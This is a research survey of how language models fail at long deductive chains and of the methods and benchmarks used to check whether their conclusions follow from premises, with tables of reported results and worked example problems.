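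One of these steps gives each interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees. The correct formula is 180(n − 2)/n. For the heptagon in the problem, the wrong formula gives 252 degrees instead of about 129. A careful solver would notice the error, because no interior angle of a regular polygon can be more than 180 degrees.

The researchers also trained versions of the model with reinforcement learning, some on ordinary problems and others on problems with flawed first steps.

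| Training | Ordinary problems | Problems with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| Ordinary problems only | 41% | 19% |
| With calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| With reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| With both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

A single wrong step reduced accuracy a lot, but not to zero. After ordinary training, the model still reached about half its usual accuracy, so assuming that it can't recover from an error is too pessimistic. Instructing the model to correct any errors it noticed probably helped.

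The evidence that practice with flawed steps improves recovery is weak. With 100 problems, the standard error of each score is about 4 points, so the difference between 24% and 19% could easily be due to chance. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that their error bars overlap.

If a model can recover from errors, its accuracy levels off above zero as the chain grows. Suppose a step is correct with probability p when the previous step was correct, and with probability r when it was wrong. In the long run, the share of correct values approaches r/(1 − p + r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.05, that share is 50%. Without recovery, only 8% of runs would still be correct after 50 steps.

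### Finding the right premise

*Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines which mistakes become more common as problems get longer. The paper tests four small models on seven tasks, including multiplying long numbers and counting objects. In another task, 10 to 50 people take turns either flipping a coin over or leaving it alone, and the model must work out which side ends up on top.

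For each task, one or two kinds of error accounted for most of the failures. These became more common with more hops, while other kinds barely increased. In the coin problems with 50 people, 78.6% of the errors came from writing down the wrong name. The models were failing to find the next premise in the list, rather than failing to reason from it.

Li and colleagues then examined the models' attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. When a model wrote the wrong word, its internal signals often supported the right word too, but some heads led the model to choose the wrong one. Switching off one of the four most influential heads raised the probability of the right word by about 0.6 in a sample of errors on the coin task.

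The researchers built an automatic system to do this while a model was writing. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy over the seven tasks from 41.7% to 48.5%. When they gave the system the exact location of each error, accuracy reached 61.3%. So the model often had the information it needed but did not use it.

The newer Qwen3-8B needed much less help. It averaged 80.5% without any intervention and got 98.7% on the coin problems, compared with 48.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be the reason. They did not test any models with more than 10 billion parameters.

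Irrelevant premises can lower accuracy even when the proof is short. In *Logic Haystacks*, Sileo (2026) generated lists of 8 to 2,048 simple sentences and asked models which ones contradicted a given statement. For example, a list might include "Everyone who is happy is rich", "Mary is happy" and "Nina is rich". The first two together contradict the statement that Mary is not rich.

Sileo made the lists longer by adding irrelevant sentences without changing the proofs, so any fall in accuracy came from the search for the relevant sentences, not from extra reasoning steps. Accuracy was already poor with 128 sentences. With 1,024 sentences and a contradiction that depended on two of them, no model scored above 20%. The models often chose sentences that shared words with the right ones but did not contradict the statement.

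The added sentences were similar to the relevant ones. When Sileo replaced them with sentences from unrelated essays, the models generally did much better, so the length of the text was not the main problem. These were older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B, and they had to answer without writing any steps, though Sileo reports that written steps made little difference in early trials.

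Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, found a related fault in how models answer questions that combine facts from several documents. They analyzed 1,080 answers from six models by hand. The most persistent problem was that models made extra hops to documents the question didn't require.

### Long deductions by models from 2026

*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested eight newer models on ProloNg, a benchmark of 2,400 logic problems. Each problem consists of facts and rules in Prolog, a programming language for logic, and the model must decide whether they prove a given statement.

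Another example is a company policy. An employee may use a system if she is trained and approved for it. Approval requires an authorized system and a verified employee, verification requires a background check, and a background check requires a confirmed identity. Alice is trained, her identity is confirmed, and the HR portal is authorized, so she can use it. The proof has a depth of four, the number of rules on its longest path.

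The problems go up to a depth of 22. Half of the statements can be proved, so guessing would score 50%. All the models did well on shallow problems, but most scored close to 50% beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 kept doing well until depth 12 and GPT-5.5 until depth 16. At depth 20, GPT-5.5 scored 67%, about what a model would get if it solved a third of the problems and guessed the rest.

The abstract of an earlier version, Alnegheimish, Ilieva and Kim's *Reasoning Models Lose their Way with Long Deduction*, stated that every model's accuracy eventually fell to chance, but the full paper makes a more cautious claim.

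The proofs, which Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe as simple and linear, take much more work than their depth suggests. Each rule usually has several conditions, and each condition may need its own proof. The table gives the typical number of statements that a complete proof has to establish. The last column gives the chance, calculated as pᵗ, of a perfect proof from a model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 statements.

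| Depth | Statements in the proof | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 98% |
| 10 | 229 | 80% |
| 16 | 1,557 | 21% |
| 22 | 5,604 | 0.4% |

A very low, constant error rate per step is enough to make accuracy fall sharply as the chain grows, so the results do not show that these models cannot complete a chain of 22 inferences.

The models probably didn't attempt full proofs of the hardest problems. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two others wrote fewer than 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on average at every depth. That is fewer than four tokens for each of the 5,604 statements at depth 22.

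As the chain grew, most of the models answered more often that the statement could not be proved. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave this answer for 97 of the 100 provable statements, incorrectly identifying some necessary fact as missing.

This bias also produced correct answers for bad reasons. At the same depth, GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable statements, but identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. In another 21, it incorrectly identified a provable fact as missing. In the rest, its explanation was vague or absent. These figures are approximate because GPT-5.5 itself classified the cases, with manual checks on a tenth of the problems, and because OpenAI provides only a summary of the model's reasoning.

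Deeper problems are also longer, so the researchers ran a second test to separate the effects of depth and length. They wrote 50 programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each one, so the depth of the proof changed while the length of the text stayed the same. The table compares the results with those from the original test, where shallow problems had short programs. The scores are averages for four open models.

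| Depth | Original programs | Programs of equal length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

At depth 0, the model only has to check whether one fact is on the list. The longer program lowered accuracy on this task by 14 points, so finding the right premise is part of the difficulty. With the length held constant, accuracy also fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10, so the extra steps lower accuracy too. Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that the two effects are similar in size.

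All eight models came out between February and April 2026, and newer ones may do better. Output limits also affected some results, as the two Qwen3.5 models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, even at depth 10.

### What written working and tools change

Models can complete far more steps when they write out their working. When Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and asked only for the total, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With thinking, DeepSeek-R1 handled more than 100. The table shows the longest lists that four leading models of 2025 could add up with at least 80% accuracy. The last column uses the compounding formula to estimate how often they made mistakes.

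| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

At GPT-5's error rate, errors in routine steps would hardly affect accuracy on a five-hop school problem, so most of its mistakes would have to come from something else, such as misreading the question.

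Other remedies helped less. When Sinha and colleagues told models to check their previous total before each turn, one model family improved at first but then ran out of space, while the Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Taking the most common of several answers also helped only a little. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better, but this is possible only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones.

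A tool can remove some kinds of error almost completely. SWI-Prolog, a standard program for running Prolog, solves the largest ProloNg problems in about half a second. A short Python script could solve any SynDeduct problem, and proof checkers can verify much longer mathematical arguments.

School problems are harder to solve with a calculator, because the model first has to turn the words into a calculation. If it overlooks that James writes to his friends 32 times a week, it will set up the wrong calculation and get a wrong answer, even though the calculator does the arithmetic correctly.

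## Other ways to check that conclusions follow from premises

Deductive consistency relies on a reference solution, so it can penalize a valid solution that uses different steps. Researchers have developed at least four kinds of check that need no reference solution.

| Check | What goes in | What the check computes | What counts as a failure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps against premises | A problem and a written solution | A label for each step | A step that doesn't follow, or that uses an invented premise | Information that the solution ignored |
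| Answers against each other | Many answers from one model | How badly the answers conflict | Answers that can't all be true | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Answer against steps | A solution, edited copies and further attempts | A score from 0 to 100 | An answer that the steps don't support | A misconception shared by every attempt |
| Formal proof | Premises, a goal and a proof in a formal language | Whether a rule allows each line | A line that no rule allows | A mistake in translating the problem |

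### Agreement, validity and correctness

These checks measure different properties. A model agrees with itself if its answers don't contradict each other, reasons validly if its conclusions follow from its premises, and is correct if its answer is true. The problem about Beth's cookies, where the correct answer is 6, shows how a model can have one of these properties without another.

| Solver | Agrees with itself? | Valid steps? | Correct answer? |
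|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 4 and 2 every time and answers 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes a dozen to be 10 every time and answers 5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answers 6 by valid steps, then 6.75 after a slip | No | First attempt only | First attempt only |

### Judging each step against its premises

In 2023, Ling and colleagues gave ChatGPT whole solutions, half of them valid and half flawed, and found that it struggled to tell them apart. They proposed a format called Natural Program, in which the model numbers its statements and cites the ones that each step uses. The second step for Beth's cookies might read "8 × 12 = 96 cookies (by 4 and 5)". The checker then receives only that step and the statements it cites. HackerNoon's *Breaking Down Deductive Reasoning Errors in LLMs* reprints part of this work.

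The drawback is that the tested model has to write in this format. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, start from an ordinary solution instead. They define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to check it. Their method has four stages:

1. A language model finds the premises of each step.
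2. It checks the step by itself for mathematical errors.
3. It checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises.
4. A program looks for steps that passed both checks but have a faulty premise, and labels them accumulation errors.

An accumulation error is the same as a propagated error, such as the final addition in the model-train problem. With separate labels, nobody has to decide in advance whether a propagated error counts as a correct step.

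The method depends on finding the right premises. GPT-4o found 94% of them on GSM8K and 90% on MATH, but about 30% of the premises it listed for MATH were unnecessary. These extra premises only add clutter, but leaving out a needed one can make a valid step impossible to check. The checker was 6 to 16 percentage points more accurate at identifying errors when it was given only the premises instead of the whole solution.

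Showing a checker only a step's premises can also hide a mistake. In James's letter problem, the 32 that Phi-4 overlooked might not appear among the premises of its faulty step. A lenient checker might then accept the step, but a strict one should still object, because the premises don't establish that James writes only once a week.

Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, ask whether each step is valid and whether it is grounded, meaning that every premise comes from the problem or from an earlier conclusion.

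In their example, every game on a certain list either won critical acclaim or sold a million copies. *Legend of Zelda* is on the list and did not win acclaim, so it must have sold a million. A faulty solution gets there in two steps:

- *Zelda* is on the list, so it won acclaim. This step is grounded but invalid, because the game could be on the list for its sales.
- *Zelda* won acclaim, and any acclaimed game sells a million copies, so it sold a million. This step is valid but not grounded, because the solution invented the rule about acclaimed games.

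Sadeddine and Suchanek labeled 5,194 steps from 1,409 solutions to logic problems. A correct final answer was a poor guide to whether the steps were valid. In Llama 2's solutions to FOLIO, a set of varied logic problems based on real-life examples, 51% of all steps were valid, compared with 53% of the steps in solutions with correct answers.

They also compared several automatic checkers. The table gives results for Llama 3's solutions to FOLIO, where 67% of the steps were valid.

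| Checker | Share of accepted steps that were valid | Share of valid steps accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 judges the step directly | 74% | 89% |
| Llama 3 translates the step into logic for a theorem prover | 87% | 55% |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 81% | 64% |
| VANESSA with exact word matching | 97% | 26% |

Accepting every step would score 67% in the first column, so Llama 3's direct judgments were only slightly better than no check. The strictest checker rarely approved an invalid step, but it rejected most valid ones.

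VANESSA, Sadeddine and Suchanek's system, uses fixed rules to turn sentences into logic, and uses a language model only to check whether one short statement implies another. It also restricts the rules of deduction so that, unlike in classical logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

Even this limited use of a language model can let errors through. One step concluded that Djokovic is a professional tennis player from the premises that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete. VANESSA accepted the step because the language model judged that being an athlete implied being a tennis player in this case. Sadeddine and Suchanek think the model probably drew on background knowledge that Djokovic plays tennis.

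Strict step-by-step checks have also been useful on much harder mathematics. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a method that requires a model to expand each step of a proof in detail and justify every outside theorem. The method rejected all 10 flawed proofs in a set of 21, while a model that judged each proof as a whole rejected 8. But it also failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid proofs. One of these relied on a convention that specialists take for granted but the model did not recognize. The sample is too small to estimate how often either kind of mistake happens in general.

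### Looking for contradictions between answers

Suppose a model answers three separate questions by stating that A > B, B > C and C > A. Any one of these could be true, but they can't all be true. A tester who doesn't know the right order can therefore tell that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one.

Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, turned this idea into a score. They ask a model to compare every pair of objects in a set and draw an arrow for each answer. A loop of arrows, such as A to B to C and back to A, is a contradiction. They then look for the order that conflicts with the fewest answers. For N objects, the score is:

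Inconsistency = (answers that conflict with the order) ÷ (N(N − 1)/2)

Asking about each pair of three objects in both directions gives six answers. If the model gives the circular answers in both directions, at least two of the six must change to remove the loop. Dividing by 3, the largest number that could ever need to change, gives an inconsistency of 2/3, or 67%. Finding the best order is slow for large sets, so Lin and colleagues use an approximation that can make the score too high.

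They asked 12 models to put three sets of 20 items in chronological order. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest inconsistency on all three sets, between 1% and 10%. OpenAI's o4-mini had between 4% and 15%, and Llama-3-8B between 24% and 27%. These questions depend on remembered dates as well as reasoning, so a contradiction may come from uncertain knowledge.

In another test, models compared positions on an invented map. They were given all the facts needed to determine the right answers, so the score was the error rate. GPT-4o made no mistakes when it received the coordinates of every point, but it got about 72% of comparisons wrong when it received only each point's position relative to the one before. The error rate was about 26% for DeepSeek-R1, and 3% or less for o4-mini. For some models, following a chain of relations was much harder than comparing positions directly, which fits the losses over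 several hops on other tasks.

A model can pass a contradiction check even if all its answers are false. If the true order is C > B > A, the answers A > B, B > C and A > C are all wrong but don't contradict each other. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that places every country at the North Pole.

*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to a single problem. The model writes five solutions, then compares them in pairs, picking the better one each time. Each trial uses only four comparisons, the fewest that can connect all five solutions. A program uses the results to rank the solutions and give each a share of the total preference.

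The comparisons in one trial can't form a loop, so a circular preference shows up only when trials are compared. With three solutions, one trial might include A > B and B > C, which puts A first. Another might include B > C and C > A, which puts B first. The ranking changes even though the model answers each comparison the same way every time.

The score is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the preference is spread. For shares p, the entropy H is −Σ p log p. Chaudhury and colleagues calculate three quantities:

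- Total uncertainty is the entropy of the average ranking.
- Within-trial ambiguity is the average entropy of the separate rankings.
- Across-trial instability is the total minus the within-trial ambiguity.

The following example has two solutions and two trials, with entropy in bits.

| Model's preference | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Total | Within | Across |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but reversed | 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
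| None | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Across-trial instability was a sign of unreliable answers, but within-trial ambiguity tended to accompany correct answers on reasoning tasks, perhaps because the model had found several good solutions without favoring one.

The usual way to detect unreliable answers is to measure how much they differ across repeated attempts, but a model that always produces the same flawed solution would look stable. On 500 MATH problems, adding across-trial instability slightly raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for separating reliable from unreliable cases, from 0.82 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On HotpotQA, which mainly tests finding facts, the combined measure did worse than simpler measures of disagreement for the two strongest models.

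### Testing whether the answer follows from the written steps

A solution can also go wrong between its last step and its answer. For example, a model might calculate the right number and copy it incorrectly. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score, or RAFS, to detect both this problem and correct answers with faulty steps. It combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

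- **Validity (P)** is high if a checking model thinks that each step follows from the problem and earlier steps. The formula gives extra weight to the weakest step.
- **Support (S)** is high if the answer follows from the written steps and changes as expected when someone edits one of them.
- **Consensus (C)** is high if 16 further attempts mostly reach the same answer.
- **Stability (D)** is high if the attempts with the most common answer also use similar reasoning.

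The score is a weighted geometric mean:

RAFS = 100 × P^w₁ × S^w₂ × C^w₃ × D^w₄

The weights add up to 1. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to each number so that a program can take logarithms. An ordinary average would let three high numbers make up for a very low one. With equal weights, three values of 0.9 and one of 0 have an ordinary average of 0.675 but a geometric mean close to zero.

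The formula is less strict when a value is low but not zero. If the other three values are 0.9, RAFS is still 62 with a validity of 0.2, and 29 with a validity of 0.01. The weights and the threshold for accepting a solution therefore matter a lot, and Shukla and colleagues haven't yet set them. Their system also reports the four values separately, so a reviewer can notice low validity even when the overall score is moderate.

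In one of their examples, the problem is to find the profit on an item bought for $40 and sold for $55. The solution miscalculates 55 − 40 as 10, then adds an unexplained "$5 adjustment" to reach the correct answer of $15. Consensus could be high if the model makes the same mistakes each time, but validity should be low.

To test support, an editor could change the 10 in the first step to 15 and leave the adjustment in place. An answer based on the written steps should rise from $15 to $20. If it stays at $15, something other than the steps may have determined it. But a capable model might also correct the edited steps because they no longer make sense, and answer $15. The test would then give the model a low support score even though the correction was sensible.

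The edits have to satisfy strict rules, and a solution gets no score if fewer than two edits pass. If 55% of edits passed, three tries would leave 43% of solutions without a score, and five would leave 13%. Shukla and colleagues estimate that the full method would use 12 to 25 times as much text as answering the question alone. They have published a plan for testing the score on GSM8K and MATH but no results.

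Consensus and stability also favor solutions that a model produces often. If a problem is hard enough that only one attempt in 16 succeeds, the valid solution will differ from most of the others. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that different reasoning isn't always a bad sign, since two different proofs of the same result can both be valid.

### Proofs that a program can check

A formal proof leaves much less to judgment. Each line has to follow from earlier lines by a rule on a fixed list, and a program can check whether it does. For example, a proof of A → C from the premises A → B and B → C could go as follows:

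1. Assume A.
2. From A and A → B, conclude B.
3. From B and B → C, conclude C.
4. C follows from assuming A, so conclude A → C.

The program would reject a solution that skipped to C without a rule that allowed it. It would accept any valid proof, even one that took an unusual route.

Most formal languages are complicated, which makes it hard to tell whether a model has failed at logic or at notation. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) uses a language simple enough to explain in a short prompt. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, includes 15 tasks, such as writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing parts. The checker tolerates small slips in notation and reports the first real error.

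ProofGrid distinguishes between models that score almost the same on ordinary mathematics tests. The table compares final-answer accuracy on 500 MATH problems with scores on one of the simpler proof-writing tasks.

| Model | MATH problems | Proof writing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models' scores are within 4 points of each other on MATH but span 59 points on proofs. The tasks are different and formal proofs require more detail, so this gap doesn't mean that most of GPT-4.1's MATH solutions were invalid. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that the leading models often had a good plan for a proof but made mistakes in carrying it out. Those models did well on several of the basic tasks, but some of the hardest tasks were too difficult for every model in the study.

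Arkoudas and Batzoglou also compared each model's proofs with its answers to separate questions about the same inferences. Models often used an invalid step in a proof but rejected it when asked about it on its own. The researchers call this epistemic instability, and they found a lot of it even in top models.

A proof checker can't correct a mistake made in translating a school problem from words into formal notation. ProofGrid avoids this translation by stating its problems in formal notation.

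### How reliable are model judges?

Apart from formal proofs and simple comparisons of answers, most of these checks use a language model as a judge. Three studies from 2026 tested these judges on solutions with known flaws.

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) takes 450 solutions whose steps had all passed human review and replaces one step in each with a plausible but illogical version. In the first test, the judge is given the steps up to and including the replaced one and must decide whether that last step follows. In the second, it is given the whole solution and must find the bad step. Running the same tests on the original solutions measures false alarms.

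| Judge | Bad steps detected | False alarms on good steps | Exact location found | False alarms on good solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

Even a fairly low rate of false alarms matters when most steps are correct. If 10% of the steps in a set of solutions were wrong, then at these rates only about half of the steps o4-mini flagged would really be wrong, and about a quarter of those DeepSeek-V3.1 flagged.

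The judges were also poor at noticing missing steps. When Mittal and Arike deleted 70% of the steps from the middle of each solution, the judges still gave an average completeness score of about 3 out of 4. GPT-4.1, which could see the deleted steps, gave the same solutions an average of 2.2. There were no human scores for comparison.

Other judges are too strict about unusual methods. Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026), in *Beyond the Answer Key*, tested how three open models judged solutions to simple equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. One unusual solution starts by doubling both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10, which is unnecessary but valid. The models accepted 92% to 98% of valid solutions in the usual form, but rejected 76% to 85% of valid solutions that contained an unusual step.

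The models' accuracy at finding the first error, or reporting that there was none, fell from at least 86% on ordinary solutions to between 14% and 24% on unusual ones. This bias is similar to the one that comes from using a single reference solution, which judging steps directly is supposed to avoid.

Taking the majority verdict of seven attempts didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse. Further training helped, although the best method differed between models. After training on explanations refined by a Gemini model, Phi-4-Reasoning correctly judged the steps of 97% of the unusual solutions. The training problems used the same kinds of unusual step as the test, so it is unclear how well the improvement would carry over to other kinds.

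The hardest case for a judge may be a flawed solution with the right answer. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 1,001 such solutions, based mostly on GSM8K and MATH problems. (This is a different Sun from the one who wrote the study of research proofs.) To make them, the researchers removed a necessary fact from the problem, deleted a step, shuffled the steps, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

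The nine models in the study got at least 94.7% of the original problems right, and almost always rejected solutions with wrong answers. But GPT-5 detected the flaws in only 51.6% of the solutions with right answers. The best judge, Claude Fable 5, detected them in 83.4%, and four models designed for grading detected them in between 42% and 68%.

People did better than most of the models. The researchers recruited 195 American adults, who solved 80.8% of the problems they received and caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer. The comparison somewhat favors the people because their problems all came from GSM8K, while the models also had harder ones from MATH.

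In one example, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The flawed solution correctly concludes that he has 20 trucks, but it relies on invented principles. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student hadn't written. Sun and colleagues argue that models often work out the answer first and then grade any solution that reaches it too leniently.

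Some of the disagreement is about standards. When the steps were in the wrong order, GPT-5.4 described the order as "not ideal" but found no real flaw, and many teachers would agree. People were close to chance at spotting deleted steps. But the instructions said to take marks off for these faults, so a careful judge should have done so.

The researchers also tested whether the answer itself affected the verdict. In four open models, they replaced the internal signals for the correct answer with signals for a wrong one, which turned between 52% and 86% of the mistaken approvals into rejections. The answer therefore influences the verdict, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution.

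These results suggest caution about false-positive rates measured by model judges, because judges tend to approve flawed solutions when their final answers are right. Judges can also err in the other direction, as Mang and colleagues' judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was stricter than their human annotators.

### Written steps and the model's computation

All four kinds of check examine the text a model writes, which is only part of how it reaches an answer. The model produces each word through many internal calculations, which may determine the answer before the model writes any steps, or use information that the steps leave out. Mittal and Arike cite experiments in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer but not its stated reasons.

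How the model found its answer doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the conclusion is justified, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found. It matters more for predicting what the model will do next. If the model found the answer some other way and then wrote a valid argument for it, that argument is weak evidence that the model could solve a similar problem with a different answer. Changing the numbers and testing the model again would check that more directly.

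## Current models on altered and newly written school problems

The model may already have seen the original version of an altered problem, so a more direct test is to write new problems and read the solutions. In *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures*, Boye and Moëll (2025) used 50 problems, 46 of which they wrote themselves and four of which came from a Swedish puzzle book. The problems need only high-school mathematics, though many are more like puzzles than homework. Eight models attempted each problem once, and Boye, an experienced teacher, graded all 400 solutions by hand.

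| Model | Right answer, right solution | Right answer, wrong solution | Right solution, wrong answer | Final-answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 40 | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| o1 | 37 | 2 | 1 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| o1-preview | 30 | 2 | 2 | 64% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 23 | 3 | 1 | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 3 | 2 | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10 | 1 | 0 | 22% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8% |

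The models gave 211 correct answers, and 21 of these (10%) came with a wrong solution. Boye and Moëll report 5% because they divide by all 400 attempts. Some of the 21 were probably lucky guesses, since several problems ask whether something is possible.

Some of the other mistakes look like habits carried over from familiar problems. In one problem, set A has n numbers and set B has n + 1. The task is to build a sequence of 2n + 1 numbers that alternates between the sets and begins and ends with a number from A. The sequence needs n + 1 numbers from A, which has only n, but nothing forbids using a number twice. If A is {1} and B is {2, 3}, then 1, 2, 1 works. Six of the eight models failed because their solutions assumed that each number could be used only once. Most models succeeded when Boye and Moëll put a similar question in terms of lottery tickets.

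### The numbers on a cube

In the problem with the most right answers paired with wrong solutions, the solver must decide whether the numbers 1 to 12 can be placed on the edges of a cube, one per edge, so that the four numbers around each face add up to the same sum. If they can, the solver must also give that sum.

The numbers add up to 78. Each edge belongs to two faces, so the six faces add up to 156, and each face must add up to 156 ÷ 6 = 26. Every model except Mixtral got this far. But the calculation shows only that the sum has to be 26 if an arrangement exists. Several models concluded from the lack of a remainder that one does exist.

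That inference is invalid. If 300 replaces the 12, the numbers add up to 366 and each face would need a sum of 122, which is also a whole number. But any face that includes the 300 sums to more than 122, so no arrangement is possible.

A complete solution has to give an arrangement that works, such as this one, with each side face seen from outside the cube.

| Side face | Bottom edge | Top edge | Left edge | Right edge | Sum |
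|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 3 | 10 | 1 | 12 | 26 |
| Right | 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 26 |
| Back | 6 | 7 | 2 | 11 | 26 |
| Left | 9 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 26 |

The bottom face (3 + 8 + 6 + 9) and the top face (10 + 4 + 7 + 5) also add up to 26. DeepSeek-R1 tried to find an arrangement but made a mistake, and only o3-mini solved the whole problem correctly.

Deductive consistency would probably not detect this fault. The solutions lack an argument, but their values of 78, 156 and 26 are all correct. Adding an arrangement to the reference solution would not help much, because many different arrangements are valid.

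Newer models have superseded all eight, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The problems have been public since early 2025, so a high score from a newer model could partly reflect memorization.

### What each kind of change tests

Most researchers alter existing problems instead of writing new ones, and different alterations test different abilities. The table shows four alterations of the problem in which Beth bakes 96 cookies for 16 people to share equally.

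| Change | Example | Correct response | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Beth bakes five batches for 12 people | 10 each | Whether the model relies on a remembered answer |
| An irrelevant fact | Beth also bakes three loaves of bread | 6 each | Whether it can ignore information it doesn't need |
| A change that defeats the old method | Everyone must eat a different whole number of cookies, at least one each. How many people can share all 96? | At most 13 | Whether it relies on a remembered method |
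| Contradictory premises | The 16 people share the cookies equally and eat 7 each | Point out that this would take 112 cookies | Whether it checks that the problem makes sense |

A model that has learned to multiply twice and then divide would pass the first test without having memorized Beth's problem. It would fail the third test, where a solver has to notice that 1 + 2 + … + 13 is 91 but adding 14 brings the total to 105.

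### New numbers and irrelevant facts

The best-known set of altered school problems is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, changed the names and numbers, and found that accuracy fell. In some versions they also added clauses, and a single irrelevant one lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Many people took this as evidence that language models don't really reason.

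*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines the claim with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Accuracy on the main set fell by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of 20 models. The altered problems also tended to have larger whole numbers than the originals, which partly or fully explained the fall in several cases. (The same objection applies to the DeduCE results.) Only two of the models seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

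The effect of irrelevant facts also depends heavily on the model. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that only GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, did far worse when distracting material was added. Most changes of wording and format also had little effect on the stronger models.

A study from the University of Pennsylvania and Arizona State University found much larger drops. In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) changed only the numbers in existing problems, then tested six open models on 6,701 altered versions of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 altered versions of 268 MATH problems. The table shows accuracy for the four newer models when they wrote out their steps.

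| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, altered | MATH, original | MATH, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.0% | 81.1% | 99.9% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 97.0% | 73.8% | 99.6% | 67.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.3% | 72.6% | 99.9% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.7% | 69.0% | 89.8% | 45.2% |

These gaps are large enough to matter, but they overstate the models' weakness. A program generated the new answer keys, and Zhou and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the altered GSM8K answers and 17% of the altered MATH answers are wrong. A perfect solver would therefore score about 92% on the altered GSM8K problems and 83% on the altered MATH problems.

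They report that removing the faulty items made only a modest difference. However, if DeepSeek never matched a wrong answer key by chance, removing those items should raise its scores to about 80% on GSM8K and 81% on MATH. It would then recover 6 of the 23 points it lost on GSM8K and 14 of the 32 on MATH.

New numbers can also add a difficulty that the original problem lacked. If a group needs 4.3 boxes of books, for example, the solver has to realize that the group must buy 5. In a separate run, Llama-3.1-8B wrote programs and scored 83.6% on the original GSM8K problems and 69.2% on the altered ones. Automatic rounding raised the second score to 76.0%, closing about half the gap. Failing to round up is still a mistake, but it is not evidence that the model had memorized the original answer.

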